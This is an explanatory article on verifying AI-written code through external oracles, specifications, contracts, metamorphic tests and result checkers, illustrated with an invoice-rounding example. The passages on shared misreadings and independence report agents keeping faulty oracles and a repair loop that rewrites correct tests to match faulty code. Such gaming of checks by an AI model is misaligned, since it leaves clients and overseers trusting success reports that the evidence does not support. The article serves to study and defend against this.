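# Checking AI-generated code independently: external oracles and second models

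## What it takes to check a program, and why the author's own tests are weak evidence

Checking AI-generated code independently means judging it by evidence from outside the AI system that wrote it. Coding agents, which are AI systems that edit files and run commands with little supervision, now write large amounts of software and often write the tests for it too. When such an agent reports that every test passes, the same system has produced both the code and the evidence that it works. For better evidence, engineers look to an external oracle, which is a check based on something the agent neither wrote nor can change, such as a written contract, an older program that does the same job, or recorded data. Where no firmer evidence can settle whether the code is correct, they rely on the judgement of a second AI model, often one instructed to find faults.

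The *producer* is the agent or group of agents that wrote the code. The *verifier* is the program, second model or person that provides evidence about the code.

### The parts of a test

A test has four parts: an input, the program, the output that the program returns, and the *test oracle*, which decides whether that output is correct. Mughal and Bilal (2026), in *LLM-Based Test Oracles*, illustrate them with a function that recognises leap years. A year is a leap year if it is divisible by 4, except that a year divisible by 100 must also be divisible by 400. The function returns false for 1900. A computer could collect a million more such outputs in a moment, but the oracle needs the calendar rule to decide whether they are correct, and it has to get that rule from somewhere.

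In a test file, the oracle is usually an *assertion*, a condition that makes the test fail when it does not hold. "The answer for 1900 is false" is a strong assertion. "Every year with the answer true is divisible by 4" is weaker, because a function that wrongly returns true for 1900 would still pass. Identical assertions can also differ in their value as evidence, since one tester may have worked out the expected answer from the calendar rule while another copied it from the function's output.

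Leap years are easy to look up, but most programs have no list of right answers to check against, and working them out by hand takes a lot of effort. Testers call this difficulty the *oracle problem*. William Howden introduced the term "test oracle" in 1978, and Elaine Weyuker gave the problem its classic statement in 1982, in *On Testing Non-Testable Programs*. Weyuker called a program non-testable if no oracle for it exists, or if finding the correct output is possible in theory but too hard in practice. Some programs are non-testable because people wrote them to find an answer nobody knew, others because they produce more output than anyone can check. Weyuker also discussed a subtler case, in which the tester misunderstands the specification and unknowingly checks the output against a different specification.

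*The Oracle Problem in Software Testing* (Barr, Harman and colleagues, 2015) surveys 694 publications from 1978 to 2012. In 317 of them, a formal specification is used to decide whether the program's output is right, and in 245 some other artefact is used, such as an earlier version of the program. Another 76 deal with faults that are obvious in almost any program, such as crashes. The remaining 56 cover cases with no automatic oracle, where a person has to judge the output from informal knowledge of what the program is for. Barr and colleagues observe that research on generating test *inputs* had made great advances over nearly four decades, but none of these advances helps to decide whether an output is right.

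### False accepts and false rejects

A *false accept* is a verdict of pass on faulty code, and a *false reject* is a verdict of fail on correct code. The survey by Barr and colleagues formalises both ideas. It defines an oracle D as a partial function from a sequence of test activities (what the tester did to the program and what came back) to true or false, so D may return no verdict for some sequences. It also defines a ground truth G, an imaginary oracle that always gives the right answer. D is *sound* if D(a) implies G(a) for every sequence a, so that D never accepts wrong behaviour. D is *complete* if G(a) implies D(a) for every a, so that D accepts all right behaviour. Either property is easy to achieve on its own, because an oracle that rejects everything is sound and one that accepts everything is complete, but in general no oracle has both.

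These definitions apply to single runs, but a verdict on a piece of code covers every run it will ever make. A false accept can therefore occur either because the oracle approves a wrong output or because no test uses an input on which the code breaks, even if the oracle is faultless. A false reject requires a mistake in the check itself. Sion and April (2026) report such mistakes in *Who Verifies the Builder?*, which describes an experiment with AI verifiers. In two runs of the experiment, a correct program failed because the verifier's tests required a service to accept passwords made of unencodable characters, a point the specification left open.

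A false reject gives someone a reason to investigate, and they can then find the bad test, but after a false accept the work stops and the code goes into use.

### What the client wants, what the specification requires, what the program does

A function that calculates an invoice total is a small example. The invoice has three lines of 1.05 euros each, the tax rate is 10%, and an amount exactly halfway between two cents rounds up. The function can apply the tax in two ways.

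- Rounding per line: the tax on 1.05 is 0.105, which becomes 0.11. Each line comes to 1.16, and the invoice to 3.48.
- Rounding once: the lines add up to 3.15 and the tax on that is 0.315, which becomes 0.32. The invoice comes to 3.47.

Both methods follow the instruction to round halves up. The exact total is 3.465 euros, and each rounding adds half a cent, so rounding three times adds one cent more than rounding once. On an invoice with 300 such lines, the two methods differ by 1.50 euros.

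Whether a given total counts as an error depends on what one compares it with. Pamela Zave and Michael Jackson set out the relevant distinctions in *Four dark corners of requirements engineering* (1997), and Sion and April apply them to coding agents. The *requirement* R is what the client wants, here invoices that agree with the client's books. The *specification* S is the written statement of what the program must do. The *program* P is the code that actually runs. A fourth item, W, covers assumptions about the surroundings, for example that prices reach the function without tax already in them. Development has succeeded when two conditions hold:

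P ⊨ S, and S ∧ W ⊨ R.

The program satisfies the specification, and any program that does so will give the client what they want, provided the assumptions are true.

Each of these can fail while the others hold. If the specification gives the tax rate but not when to round, a program can satisfy it fully and still produce totals that the client's accountant rejects. If the specification gives a clear rounding rule but the code breaks it by rounding halves down, the error is in the program. And if the prices already include tax, a program that correctly implements a sensible specification will charge the tax twice.

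A test whose expected values come from the specification S compares the program P with S only on the inputs that someone thought to try. It cannot show that S itself is wrong, because S determines which results count as correct. For this reason, Sion and April hold that verification against a specification closes only the gap between specification and program. They leave the gap between client and specification to human approval, and false assumptions about the surroundings to evidence from the running system.

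A client can supply an expected value directly, such as a past invoice with a total of 3.47. A test using that value bypasses the specification and compares the program with what the client wants, though only for that one invoice. Writing tests can also reveal an omission in the specification before anything runs, because the tester has to decide when to round before writing down an expected total. A careful tester would ask the client, while a less careful one would just pick an answer.

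### How a coding agent finishes a job

Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, works in a loop. It gathers context, takes action, verifies the result and starts again if necessary. Anthropic's *How Claude Code works* gives the example of a request to fix failing tests. The agent runs the test suite, reads the errors, searches for and reads the relevant source files, edits them, and runs the tests again.

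OpenAI's agent Codex has much the same design, and Bolin (2026) describes its loop in *Unrolling the Codex agent loop*. A controlling program sends the user's request to the language model, which replies with either a call to a tool, such as a command to run, or a message for the user. After a tool call, the controlling program carries out the command, appends the output to the conversation and queries the model again. This repeats until the model returns a message instead of a tool call. That message ends the turn, whether it is a report that the work is done or a question for the user. The loop itself does not require any test to run first.

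According to Anthropic's *Loop engineering*, Claude stops working on an ordinary request when it judges that it has completed the task or needs more context. Anthropic's *Best practices* warns that without a check to run, the agent stops when the work "looks done". It advises users to supply a check that returns a pass or a fail, so that the agent keeps going until the work passes. It also suggests having a fresh model try to refute the result, so that the agent that did the work does not also grade it.

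AI agents vary widely in how much they test when the choice is left to them. Chen, Peng and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking the Value of Agent-Generated Tests for LLM-Based Software Engineering Agents*, examined records of six models from late 2025, each working on the same 500 real software issues with only a brief recommendation to test edge cases. GPT-5.2 created new test files for 2.4% of the issues and MiniMax M2 for 98.6%, yet GPT-5.2 solved more of them, 71.8% against 61.0%. In the test files of the five models that wrote enough to compare, print statements outnumbered assertions. A print statement contains no oracle, so the model decides whether the printed value looks right, and the file holds no expected result that anyone else could examine later.

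Pasternak, Langley and colleagues (2026) found in *Can Coding Agents Write and Transpile Unit Tests?* that, when asked to write a test suite, current agents cover more of the code than the human-written suites do. But in 11.1% of the 675 runs they examined in detail, the agent kept a faulty oracle, in some cases one that preserved behaviour the agent had recognised as wrong.

### When the code and its tests share a misreading

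Now suppose the invoice specification does contain the rule, which is to round the tax once per invoice. The agent misreads it as a rule to round on every line and writes the function that way. It then writes a test and works out the expected total from the same misreading, which gives 3.48. The function returns 3.48, so the test passes and the agent reports that the invoice function works, although the correct total is 3.47.

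Sion and April describe the general mechanism. The producer forms an interpretation Ŝ of the specification S, derives both the program and the tests from Ŝ, and revises until the two agree. If Ŝ differs from S, the program and tests can agree perfectly while both depart from S. Adding more tests derived from Ŝ does not help. A thousand more invoices, each with an expected total calculated by the per-line rule, would all pass.

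The tests do have some value. If the agent had still rounded per line but used Python's built-in rounding function, which rounds halves to the nearest even digit, the tax on each line would have been 0.10 and the total 3.45. A test for a total of 3.48 would then have failed, and the agent would have fixed the mistake. Self-written tests can catch places where the code departs from what the producer meant, but they can't check whether the producer meant the right thing.

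In an invented example, 80 of 100 invoice functions are correct, 10 contain a slip, and 10 rest on a misreading that the producer's tests share. If the tests catch 9 of the 10 slips, 91 functions pass, and 11 of those are wrong. Testing has cut the share of faulty code from 20% to about 12%, but 10 of the 11 remaining faults are misreadings. Even tests that caught every slip would leave 10 wrong functions among 90. A pass is evidence against a fault only to the extent that the fault would have made a test fail, so it is no evidence against a misreading the tests share.

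How often agents misread a specification depends on the agent and the specification. Sion and April saw no misreadings in their experiment, which used three small services with precise specifications. The producer's final program was correct in all 15 runs. Its tests still missed some of the 46 planted faults, because the producer had handled certain subtle interactions correctly without testing them. The result is reassuring for small, clear tasks, but it does not carry over to a long specification with gaps, where the producer has to settle many points like the rounding rule by itself.

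Human programmers have the same problem. Testing experts have long advised programmers against testing their own programs, and standards for critical software require verification by people independent of the developers. With an agent, though, the interpretation of the requirements, the code, the expected values and the report that the work is finished can all come from one conversation, with no point at which a second person would have asked about the rounding. The client receives a function that returns 3.48, a test that expects 3.48 and a report of success, and needs some source other than the agent to settle which total is right.

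## How to tell whether a verdict comes from outside the producer

Suppose someone adds a second test to the invoice function that expects 3.47. The two tests differ by one digit, and nothing in the test file shows which to trust. The client has to find out where each number came from.

Mughal and Bilal built their review of test oracles around this problem. They separate three questions that one can ask about any verdict:

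- *Source of authority*: what would one point to in defending the pass or the fail?
- *Form*: what shape does the check take? It may be a single expected value, such as 3.47, or a general property, such as "the tax is the rate times the sum of the lines, rounded once". It may also be a *metamorphic relation*, which compares two related runs. Listing the same invoice lines in a different order, for example, should not change the total.
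- *Mechanism*: what computes the pass or the fail? A computer may run the assertion, a proof tool may try to prove it, or a person or a model may read the output and judge it.

The same source can be used with many forms and mechanisms. For example, the client's rounding rule can supply an expected value or a general property, and a test runner, an accountant or a model can apply either. The check itself shows its form and mechanism but often not its source. Mughal and Bilal hold that the source limits how far one can trust the verdict.

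### Seven sources of authority

Mughal and Bilal distinguish seven sources. Most correspond to classes in Barr and colleagues' older survey, but the model's own knowledge is new. The table applies each source to an invoice function that returns 3.48, for a client whose written rule is to round the tax once per invoice.

| Source | What the verdict rests on | Verdict on a total of 3.48 |
|---|---|---|
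| Specification-derived | A written description of the intended behaviour | The written rule gives 3.47, so the function fails |
| Implementation-derived | The current code, or the tests that already exist for it | The current code returns 3.48, so the function passes |
| Reference-differential | A separate program that does the same job | The client's accounting package returns 3.47, so the function fails |
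| Regression-from-prior-version | An earlier version of the same program | Last year's version returned 3.47, so the function fails |
| Human-elicited | A criterion that a person supplies for this particular check | The client's accountant looks at the invoice and rejects it |
| Model-parametric | What a model learned in training | The model may favour either rounding method, so the verdict could go either way |
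| Implicit-intrinsic | Faults that are obvious in any program | The function did not crash and returned a well-formed amount, so it passes |

Real specifications differ in how much they leave open to interpretation. Peppol, a network for exchanging electronic invoices, publishes billing rules that leave little doubt about when to round. The sender adds up the net amounts of all lines with the same tax category and rate, applies the rate to that sum, and rounds the tax to two decimals. With halves rounded up, the example invoice comes to 3.47. The sender never calculates tax for a single line, so there are no per-line tax amounts to round.

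HMRC's *Rounding on invoices and rounding at retailers*, from the British tax authority's internal manual, allows more choice. Half a penny or more of tax rounds up, but officers should also allow another method if a trader proposes one and the result is fair and reasonable. HMRC also has a concession that lets traders who issue invoices round the tax down. With the same figures in pounds, an agent working from this guidance would still have to choose between an invoice total of 3.46 and 3.47, or 3.48 if officers accept rounding per line as fair.

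### What the review found

Mughal and Bilal searched three databases for peer-reviewed work, published since January 2021, in which a language model produces a test oracle or helps to determine one. The search returned 2,436 records, of which 2,245 remained after duplicates were removed. Claude Opus 4.8 screened the titles and abstracts and kept 178. The two researchers checked all 178 and a sample of 207 records that the model had rejected, and found one mistake in that sample. Reading the full texts left 54 studies, and following citations to and from these added 29, for a total of 83.

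Thirty-five studies relied mainly on a written description of the intended behaviour, which was in ordinary language in 23 of them. Another 17 relied mainly on the existing code and its tests, 17 on the model's own knowledge, 7 on criteria from a person, 5 on a separate program and 2 on an earlier version. No study relied mainly on crashes or similar obvious faults, partly because the review excluded designs in which the model had no part in the oracle.

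In 42 of the 83 studies, just over half, the oracle used no specification. Such oracles can check code that was never specified, but anyone who challenges their verdicts has less to consult. Mughal and Bilal estimate that their screening missed about four eligible studies, and if all four used a specification, the share without one would fall below half. Their review also excluded preprints.

Classifying the studies also took judgement, and two rounds of classification agreed on the main source in 40 of 48 cases. One contested case was *Understanding LLM-Driven Test Oracle Generation*, in which Bodicoat, Jahangirova and Terragni (2025) removed the assertions from tests that expose 36 real bugs in Java programs and had two older models write new ones. In some runs the models were also given the buggy code, so their assertions might rest on that code or on what they had learned about how such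 code should behave. The review lists the models' knowledge as the main source and the code as secondary.

### Why "a model judges the output" does not name a source

Two models might both reject an invoice total of 3.48. One has the client's contract and cites its rounding clause, which the client can look up. The other is given only the invoice and asked whether the total is correct, so it answers from its training. Its answer happens to be right, but it has no document to settle the dispute if the producer objects.

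When a model judges the output, its verdict may come from inside or outside the producer. In Mughal and Bilal's review, 22 studies used a model as a judge. The main source for the verdict was the model's own knowledge in 9 of them, a specification in 8, criteria from a person in 3, existing code in 1, and an earlier version in 1. Mughal and Bilal do not count a prompt such as "decide whether this output is correct" as a specification, because it does not describe what the program should do.

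A verdict that rests on a specification may not come from outside the producer either, because the producer may have written the specification. Mughal and Bilal count any inspectable description of the intended behaviour as a specification, whoever wrote it. An agent could write down "round the tax on every line", derive a test from that sentence and approve the total of 3.48, and its oracle would be specification-derived. The written sentence does help, since the client can read it and object. But the seven categories record what kind of thing a verdict rests on, not whether that thing is independent of the producer.

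### Four questions about independence

*Who wrote the rule?* If the agent wrote the rule its code is checked against, the rule may repeat any misreading of the task that is in the code. The file's history usually shows who wrote it.

Whether a verdict comes from outside the producer depends partly on who can change the check behind it. An agent that can edit the tests can turn a fail into a pass without touching the code, even if it isn't trying to cheat. In *Specification Grounding Drives Test Effectiveness for LLM Code*, Haeri and Ghelichi (2026) built a loop in which a model repairs its code and tests together, and they report that the loop can rewrite a correct test to match faulty code. The agent cannot do this to a past invoice stored where it has no write access.

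*Did the producer optimise against the check?* Someone who tries many candidates against a check and keeps the ones that do well may be selecting for a quirk of the check. Liang, Gan and colleagues (2026) measured this effect in *Auditing and Decomposing Feedback-Driven Evolution in LLM Test Generation*, using models that wrote tests for programming-contest problems. One accepted solution to each problem supplied the expected outputs. An automatic procedure altered the models' proposed inputs and kept up to three tests that exposed the most faulty programs. This seemed to raise the share of faulty programs caught by 10.6 to 13.4 percentage points, measured on programs not used in the selection.

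Liang and colleagues then ran the selected inputs through other accepted solutions and removed every test on which a solution failed or disagreed. After that, the change ranged from a loss of 1.5 points to a gain of 2.2. Two doctoral students examined a sample of the disputed inputs, and both judged about 94% of them invalid, for instance because the problem statement did not allow them. The reference program had returned answers anyway. The model had not written the reference program and nobody had tampered with it, but selecting against it still produced a mostly false improvement.

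A verdict does not come from outside the producer if it derives from the producer's own reading of the task, and a separate tester can pick up that reading from the code. Haeri and Ghelichi had a model write tests for 24 faulty functions from short task descriptions. The model caught 7 of them when it had not seen the code and none when the code was in its prompt, because its tests then matched the faulty behaviour. With the full list of rules, it caught all 24 whether or not it had seen the code.

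File history and permissions are enough to answer the questions about authorship and access, but the questions about optimisation and shared readings require a record of how the producer and the tester worked.

### Tests the producer wrote from a good specification

When a client writes a good specification and the agent derives its own tests from it, the specification comes from outside the producer but the tests do not. The value of the tests depends on how much of the specification they cover.

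For small functions, a model that writes tests in a separate call can catch nearly all faults if it has the specification. In Haeri and Ghelichi's main experiment, models wrote functions from tickets that left out the rules for unusual inputs, and a model wrote the tests in a separate call. With only the ticket and an instruction to cover edge cases, the tester caught 18 of 30 faulty functions. When it had the specification as a list of rules and wrote one test per rule, it caught all 30. With the same content in a single paragraph, it caught 27. All 3 misses involved a function that splits a sum of money into near-equal shares. The tester had the relevant rule but wrote no test that triggered the fault.

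Tests written by agents miss much more on whole applications. In *TestSuiteBench*, Egashira, Mündler-Sasahara and colleagues (2026) gave six agents detailed specifications of 165 open-source applications and asked for complete test suites. They then ran the suites on an average of 74 altered versions of each application, each of which broke one requirement. Across the agents, 88% of the tests were valid, but even the best agent's suites caught only 55.5% of the altered versions. One specification required a command to accept several file paths, but an agent tested it with only one path and so missed a version that ignored the second.

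When a valid test of this kind fails, the producer cannot easily dismiss the result, because the client's specification supports it. A pass is weaker evidence, since the producer chose which requirements to test and with what inputs.

The result also depends on who turned the task into rules. Haeri and Ghelichi had a model derive the rules from the ticket alone, and tests based on them caught only 47% of the faulty functions. Tests based on rules written by people caught all of them, and in this experiment tests written without rules did too. The derived rules mostly restated the ticket, which drew the tester's attention away from unusual inputs. Asking the model to focus on error conditions raised the figure to 100%, but the new tests also rejected a third of the correct functions. The model had made up some of the rules, including one that prohibited lower-case Roman numerals.

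### A formal specification the producer wrote

A *formal specification* states a requirement in logic, so that a proof tool can establish that the code meets it for every possible input. An agent cannot make the tool accept a false proof, but the result is not entirely external, because the tool checks the code against the specification and not against the original requirement. *claimcheck* (2026) gives the example of a specification that requires the output of a sorting program to be in increasing order. A program that always returns an empty list satisfies it, because nothing in an empty list is out of order. In the part of the paper's data written in the verification language Dafny, every specification that the researchers had labelled defective still passed verification. An agent that misreads the tax rule could likewise specify a total built from separately rounded lines and prove that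 its code returns that total.

Wang, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Are LLM-Generated Formal Specifications Faithful to Their Requirements?*, tested how well models write such specifications for code that may be wrong. They gave three models the requirements and code for 903 faulty C programs without mentioning the faults. If a specification is faithful, the proof that the code meets it should fail. For each model, only about a quarter of the programs received a well-formed specification that the researchers' procedure classified as faithful. The true share may be higher, because the procedure could not classify many of the more complex specifications.

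The models produced 1,730 well-formed specifications, and 185 of them let the faulty program pass. By the same classification, 74 of those 185 were too weak to expose the fault, and the other 111 followed the faulty code instead of the requirement.

*SWE-Proof* (2026) reports a more encouraging result for agents that fix real software issues and write their own specifications. It compared how many fixes passed the hidden tests with how many survived a further search for inputs on which the fix behaved differently from the accepted one. The success rate dropped by 27.0 points when the agents wrote structured prose, but by 0.1 when they wrote formal logic. This experiment measured the finished code, whereas Wang and colleagues measured whether a specification exposes an existing fault. Writing a formal specification may therefore help an agent get its code right, even if the same specification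 would be poor at revealing faults in code that is wrong.

### A reference program by the same model

A client could ask the same model for a second invoice function and compare the totals. If they differ, at least one program is wrong. If both return 3.48, the model may have misread the rule twice. The comparison is more informative if the second program comes from a fresh session given the client's specification but not the first program or a summary of it. The first session's interpretation then doesn't carry over, although the model may still arrive at the same one.

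Mughal and Bilal rank reference programs by independence. An independently developed reference comes first, then a comparison among existing programs, and last the agreement of several programs that one model wrote.

### A snapshot of current behaviour

A *snapshot test* stores the program's current output and fails if the output later changes. Bodicoat and colleagues point out that established test generators such as EvoSuite and Randoop typically produce such oracles, which assume that the current version is correct. If the agent takes a snapshot of the invoice function it has just written, the test will store the wrong total, 3.48, and fail when someone fixes the error.

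The same kind of file can be an external oracle if someone made it before the agent started work. Suppose the client stored the outputs of an older version before asking the agent to rewrite it. Those outputs do not depend on how the agent read the task, so they are good evidence of whether the rewrite preserves the old behaviour, though they cannot show that the old behaviour was right.

### A second model that applies a written rule

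Here the client wrote the rule, the producer cannot change it, and a different model does the grading, but the verdict may not be based on the rule. *Judging Against the Reference* (2026) describes an experiment in which researchers replaced the reference answers that judge models were given to grade against. When the new reference conflicted with what a judge had learned in training, the judge tended to grade by what it had learned. When the new reference agreed with what the judge had learned, accuracy was nearly the same as with the original reference. The task was question answering, not code, but a judge might similarly disregard a client's unusual rounding rule.

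Vague wording also lets a judge's own views affect its verdict. *Ambiguity Collapse by LLMs* (2026) points out that even with a fairly detailed rubric, a model has to decide for itself whether a borderline case fits. A judge with HMRC's manual would have to decide whether rounding per line is "fair and reasonable", and its verdict on that point would rest largely on its training. The client can limit the problem by having the judge cite the clause it applied and work out the expected total, because a person or an ordinary program can then check both.

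### Degrees of independence

Small changes to a check's setup can make it more independent of the producer. A test written in a fresh session without access to the code is more independent than one written in the same session as the code. It is even more independent if the client wrote the rules behind it and the agent cannot edit the test file. Peppol's *CEN EN16931 UBL* is close to fully independent. It lists automated rules for validating invoices against the European standard, including its tax logic, and an agent writing an invoice function did not write these rules and cannot change them. The agent could still run the validator repeatedly and adjust its code until the invoices pass.

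A source can be fully independent of the producer and still be wrong. *Isomorphism Is Not Enough* (2026) audited a benchmark of specifications in the proof language Lean and found flaws in 80 of the references meant to define the right answers. Of these, 48 expressed the requirement incorrectly in Lean, for example as "P and Q" instead of "if P, then Q". Another 21 were based on a misinterpretation of the ordinary-language description.

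Mughal and Bilal describe their ranking of sources as a conceptual claim. By trust they mean how well someone could defend a verdict, not how often such verdicts are right, and they accept that a defective specification can be worse in practice than a well-tested reference program. Error rates for each source would be hard to derive from the studies they reviewed, because 53 of the 83 used their own benchmarks and only 13 checked the oracle itself by planting faults.

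Haeri and Ghelichi compared tests based on written rules with tests based on the model's own knowledge. On three functions with tricky rules, tests that a model wrote from the ticket alone rejected correct code in 33% of checks, while tests based on the written rules never did. The advantage disappeared on 24 problems from HumanEval+, a public benchmark with detailed problem statements. There, tests based on a list of rules caught 13 of 22 faulty programs, and tests written without one caught 14. Most of those faults were ordinary logic errors, which a tester could catch using only the problem statement.

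## Checking code against a contract

A *contract* is a written, inspectable statement of what code must do. The client's rounding rule is one, but it is written in English, so someone has to turn it into a check a computer can run. Checks differ in how much they verify about each run and in how many runs they cover. A type checker covers every run but verifies little about each. Testing against past invoices verifies the exact total, but only for those invoices. A formal proof covers every run and verifies whatever properties its author was able to specify.

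| Check | What goes in | What comes out | What a pass establishes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Crash and memory-error detection | The program and some inputs | An error report, or nothing | The program did not break in these obvious ways on these inputs |
| Type checker | The source code with its type annotations | A list of type errors | No operation gets the wrong kind of value on any run, apart from code the checker skips |
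| Conformance suite | The program and a fixed list of cases | A list of failed cases | The program meets the standard on the listed cases |
| Property-based test | The program, a property and a description of valid inputs | A counterexample, or none found | The property held on every generated input |
| Metamorphic test | The program, a relation between runs and some inputs | Two runs that break the relation, or none found | The runs were consistent with each other |
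| Result checker | One input and its output, sometimes with extra evidence | Accept or reject | This output is correct, for certain or with a known chance of error |
| Proof checker | The program, a formal statement and a proof | Accept or reject | The program meets the statement on every input, under stated assumptions |

### Crashes, memory errors and types

Every program has at least one contract, which is not to crash. For languages such as C, memory-error detectors like AddressSanitizer make this contract stricter by adding a check to each memory access. The program then stops when it reads past the end of an array, even if it would otherwise have continued with a meaningless value. These tools use no information about a program's purpose, so they work on any program but can't detect that an invoice total of 3.48 is wrong.

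A type checker reads the code without running it. If the invoice function is annotated to take a list of decimal amounts and return one decimal amount, the checker will report any caller that passes in text. Both 3.47 and 3.48 are decimal amounts, so it accepts either.

Programmers can also write narrower rules that inspect source code. *Specification Before Generation* (2026) describes nine such checkers for Python code that handles things like money, time and access. For example, they flag money stored as binary floating-point numbers. These numbers cannot represent 1.05 exactly, so a tax that should fall halfway between two cents may round the wrong way. The researchers tried the checkers on eleven bad and eleven good examples. During development, they recorded two defects in the checkers, both of which caused them to miss code they should have flagged.

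### Conformance suites

A *conformance suite* is a fixed set of test cases, each with a required result. The owner of a standard usually publishes it. The suite can test any program that claims to follow the standard, but a producer that can see the cases can write code that handles only those.

Shah and Shrestha's *A Contract-Grade Verifier for LLM-Generated GPU Kernels* (2026) presents something close to a conformance suite for GPU kernels, the small programs that do the heavy arithmetic of neural networks on graphics processors. Projects that use models to write kernels usually accept a kernel if its output is close to a reference program's on a few random inputs of a single size. To pass this suite, a kernel must also be correct at other sizes, return identical bytes on five repeated runs, and handle infinity and NaN ("not a number", the floating-point result of 0/0) as the reference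 does. The suite rejected nineteen deliberately broken kernels and accepted a correct one.

Shah and Shrestha then ran ten of the twelve checks on 2,638 AI-written kernels that a public project had already accepted. At least one check failed for 62.1% of them. Some checks allow a margin for rounding error, and its size is debatable, but 39.5% of the kernels failed regardless of the margin. Most of those, 868 of 1,043, mishandled NaN or infinity. Without the contract's requirement on NaN and infinity, the 39.5% drops to 8.7%.

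### Properties tested on generated inputs

In *property-based testing*, the tester writes a property that every output must have and describes the valid inputs. A tool then generates inputs and searches for a *counterexample*, an input on which the code breaks the property. QuickCheck, a Haskell tool from 2000, made the method popular, and Hypothesis is a similar tool for Python.

The client's rounding rule can serve as such a property. A tool that generates invoices would soon find that rounding per line violates the rule, without anyone having to think of the failing invoice in advance. The counterexample could be as small as two lines of 0.05 euros, where the function returns 0.12 instead of 0.11.

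Passing a contract check on random inputs is weak evidence that code has no rare faults. If a fault affects one input in a million, a thousand random inputs have about a 0.1% chance of triggering it. Testing tools improve the odds by favouring awkward inputs such as zeros and empty lists, but they can still miss faults.

Finding properties worth testing is often the hard part, and a model can propose them. *Agentic Property-Based Testing* (Maaz, DeVoe and colleagues, 2025) describes an agent running on Claude Opus 4.1 that read the code and documentation of 100 popular Python packages, wrote property-based tests, and reported the failures it considered real bugs. It produced 984 reports at an average cost of $5.56 each. Two of the researchers reviewed a sample of 50 and judged 56% valid, and 32% both valid and worth reporting to the maintainers. Of the 21 reports that scored highest on a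 rubric, 18 were valid. One described a bug in NumPy, Python's main numerical library, that sometimes produced negative samples from a distribution with no negative values, and the maintainers merged a fix.

The agent was told to test only properties explicitly stated in the code, but it still made mistakes when the intended behaviour was unclear. It expected a function that calculates the date of Easter to always return a Sunday, and found years in which it did not. The maintainers replied that this was intended, because the function supports different calendar systems. The two reviewers also had trouble with such questions, and their initial verdicts agreed only modestly better than chance.

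### Relations between two runs

*Metamorphic testing* doesn't require knowing the correct output for any single input. The tester runs the program, changes the input systematically, runs the program again and checks how the two outputs relate. *From Untestable to Testable* (2026) traces the method to a 1998 proposal by T.Y. Chen, S.C. Cheung and S.M. Yiu and gives the simple example of squaring, where negating a number should leave the result unchanged. A tester can use one such relation to check the program on millions of generated inputs. Meta, NASA and Google have used the method.

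*Investigating Metamorphic Fuzz Oracle Enhancement via Large Language Models* (2026) defines a metamorphic relation as a necessary property of the correct algorithm. A violation therefore reveals a bug, but a pass may be only weak evidence that the code is correct, since a squaring function that always returns zero also satisfies the relation.

The choice of relation determines which errors the test can find. Reordering the invoice lines, as in the earlier example, misses the rounding error because the total stays the same under either rounding method. Merging the three lines of 1.05 into one line of 3.15 exposes it. A function that rounds once returns 3.47 both times, while one that rounds per line returns 3.48 for three lines and 3.47 for one. The tester can see that something is wrong without working out either total.

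This second relation holds only because the client's rule is to round once. It would reject correct code for a client who wants rounding per line. *Falsification-Based Verification of LLM-Generated Optimization Models* (2026) describes how relations are obtained as the method's perennial weakness, because people often guess them or mine them from data, so they may be invalid. Mathematical optimisation is a rare exception, because theory supplies provably valid relations. For example, adding a constraint to a minimisation problem can never lower the minimum.

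Rounding error can make a mathematically valid relation fail. *Kernel Contracts* (2026), which proposes a language for stating what GPU kernels must do, notes that many relations hold exactly for real numbers but only approximately in floating-point arithmetic. Unless the contract specifies how large a difference to allow, the check will reject correct kernels.

### Checking the answer instead of the program

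A *result checker* decides whether a single answer is right, whatever program produced it. *Program Correctness through Self-Certification* gives the school example of checking that a − b = c by adding c and b and seeing whether the sum is a. Manuel Blum and co-authors developed the idea for computer programs in a series of articles from 1988 onwards, and Blum and Kannan's *Designing Programs that Check Their Work* (1995) gives a full treatment.

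A sorted list takes slightly more work to check. The output must be in order and must contain exactly the items of the input. Checking the order takes one pass, but checking the items is about as hard as sorting the list again, unless the program supplies a *certificate*, extra output that makes the check easy. Suppose the input is 30, 10, 20 and the output is 10, 20, 30. The certificate is the list 2, 3, 1, which gives the input position of each output item. The checker confirms that each item matches the one at its listed position and that no position appears twice. If a faulty program returned 10, 10, 30, its certificate would have to list position 2 twice, and the checker would reject the output.

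The checker doesn't require a second sorting program or trust in whoever wrote the one being checked. It is also short enough to verify completely, and the article reports doing so with a proof tool. The same checker works for every sorting program that supplies such a certificate. It can falsely reject a correct sort if the program makes a mistake in the certificate.

Result checkers can also accept any correct answer when a task has more than one. In the dataset of programming problems behind *HARDTESTGEN* (2025), 25.4% needed a special function to judge outputs, for example because the answer was a set whose items could appear in any order.

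The method is useful when checking an answer is easier than finding it. An invoice total is no easier to check than to find, because the only way to check it is to calculate it again.

### Freivalds' test for a matrix product

The best-known result checker is for matrix multiplication. Multiplying two n × n matrices in the ordinary way takes about n³ multiplications, but a randomized test that Rūsiņš Freivalds published in 1977 checks a claimed product with about 3n². *Efficiently Correcting Matrix Products* (2016) credits this test with opening up the study of algorithms that certify their own results.

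Suppose a program claims that AB = C, where

A = [[1, 2], [3, 4]], B = [[5, 6], [7, 8]], C = [[19, 22], [43, 51]].

The last entry is wrong and should be 50. The verifier picks a vector r whose entries are randomly 0 or 1, multiplies B by r, multiplies A by the result, and compares the product, A(Br), with Cr. It never calculates AB. If C were correct, A(Br) and Cr would agree for every r. Since r has two entries, there are four possible vectors.

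| r | Br | A(Br) | Cr | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| (0, 0) | (0, 0) | (0, 0) | (0, 0) | Equal, error missed |
| (1, 0) | (5, 7) | (19, 43) | (19, 43) | Equal, error missed |
| (0, 1) | (6, 8) | (22, 50) | (22, 51) | Different, error found |
| (1, 1) | (11, 15) | (41, 93) | (41, 94) | Different, error found |

Two of the four vectors expose the error, so one round catches it with probability 1/2. *A Simplified Proof For The Application Of Freivalds' Technique* (2009) proves that the chance of missing a wrong product is at most 1/2, whatever the size of the matrices and wherever the error lies. *Human-LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof* (2026), which applies the test to a product supplied by a language model, gives a short reason. Let D = AB − C. If C is wrong, D has some nonzero entry, say in row j and column k. Fix every entry of r except the k-th. Changing r_k from 0 to 1 changes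 the j-th entry of Dr by D_jk, which is not zero, so at least one of the two choices makes that entry nonzero and exposes the error.

Twenty independent rounds therefore miss a wrong product with probability at most 2⁻²⁰, or 1 in 1,048,576. For matrices with 1,000 rows, the twenty rounds take about 60 million multiplications, compared with a billion to recompute the product. In exact arithmetic, the test never rejects a correct product.

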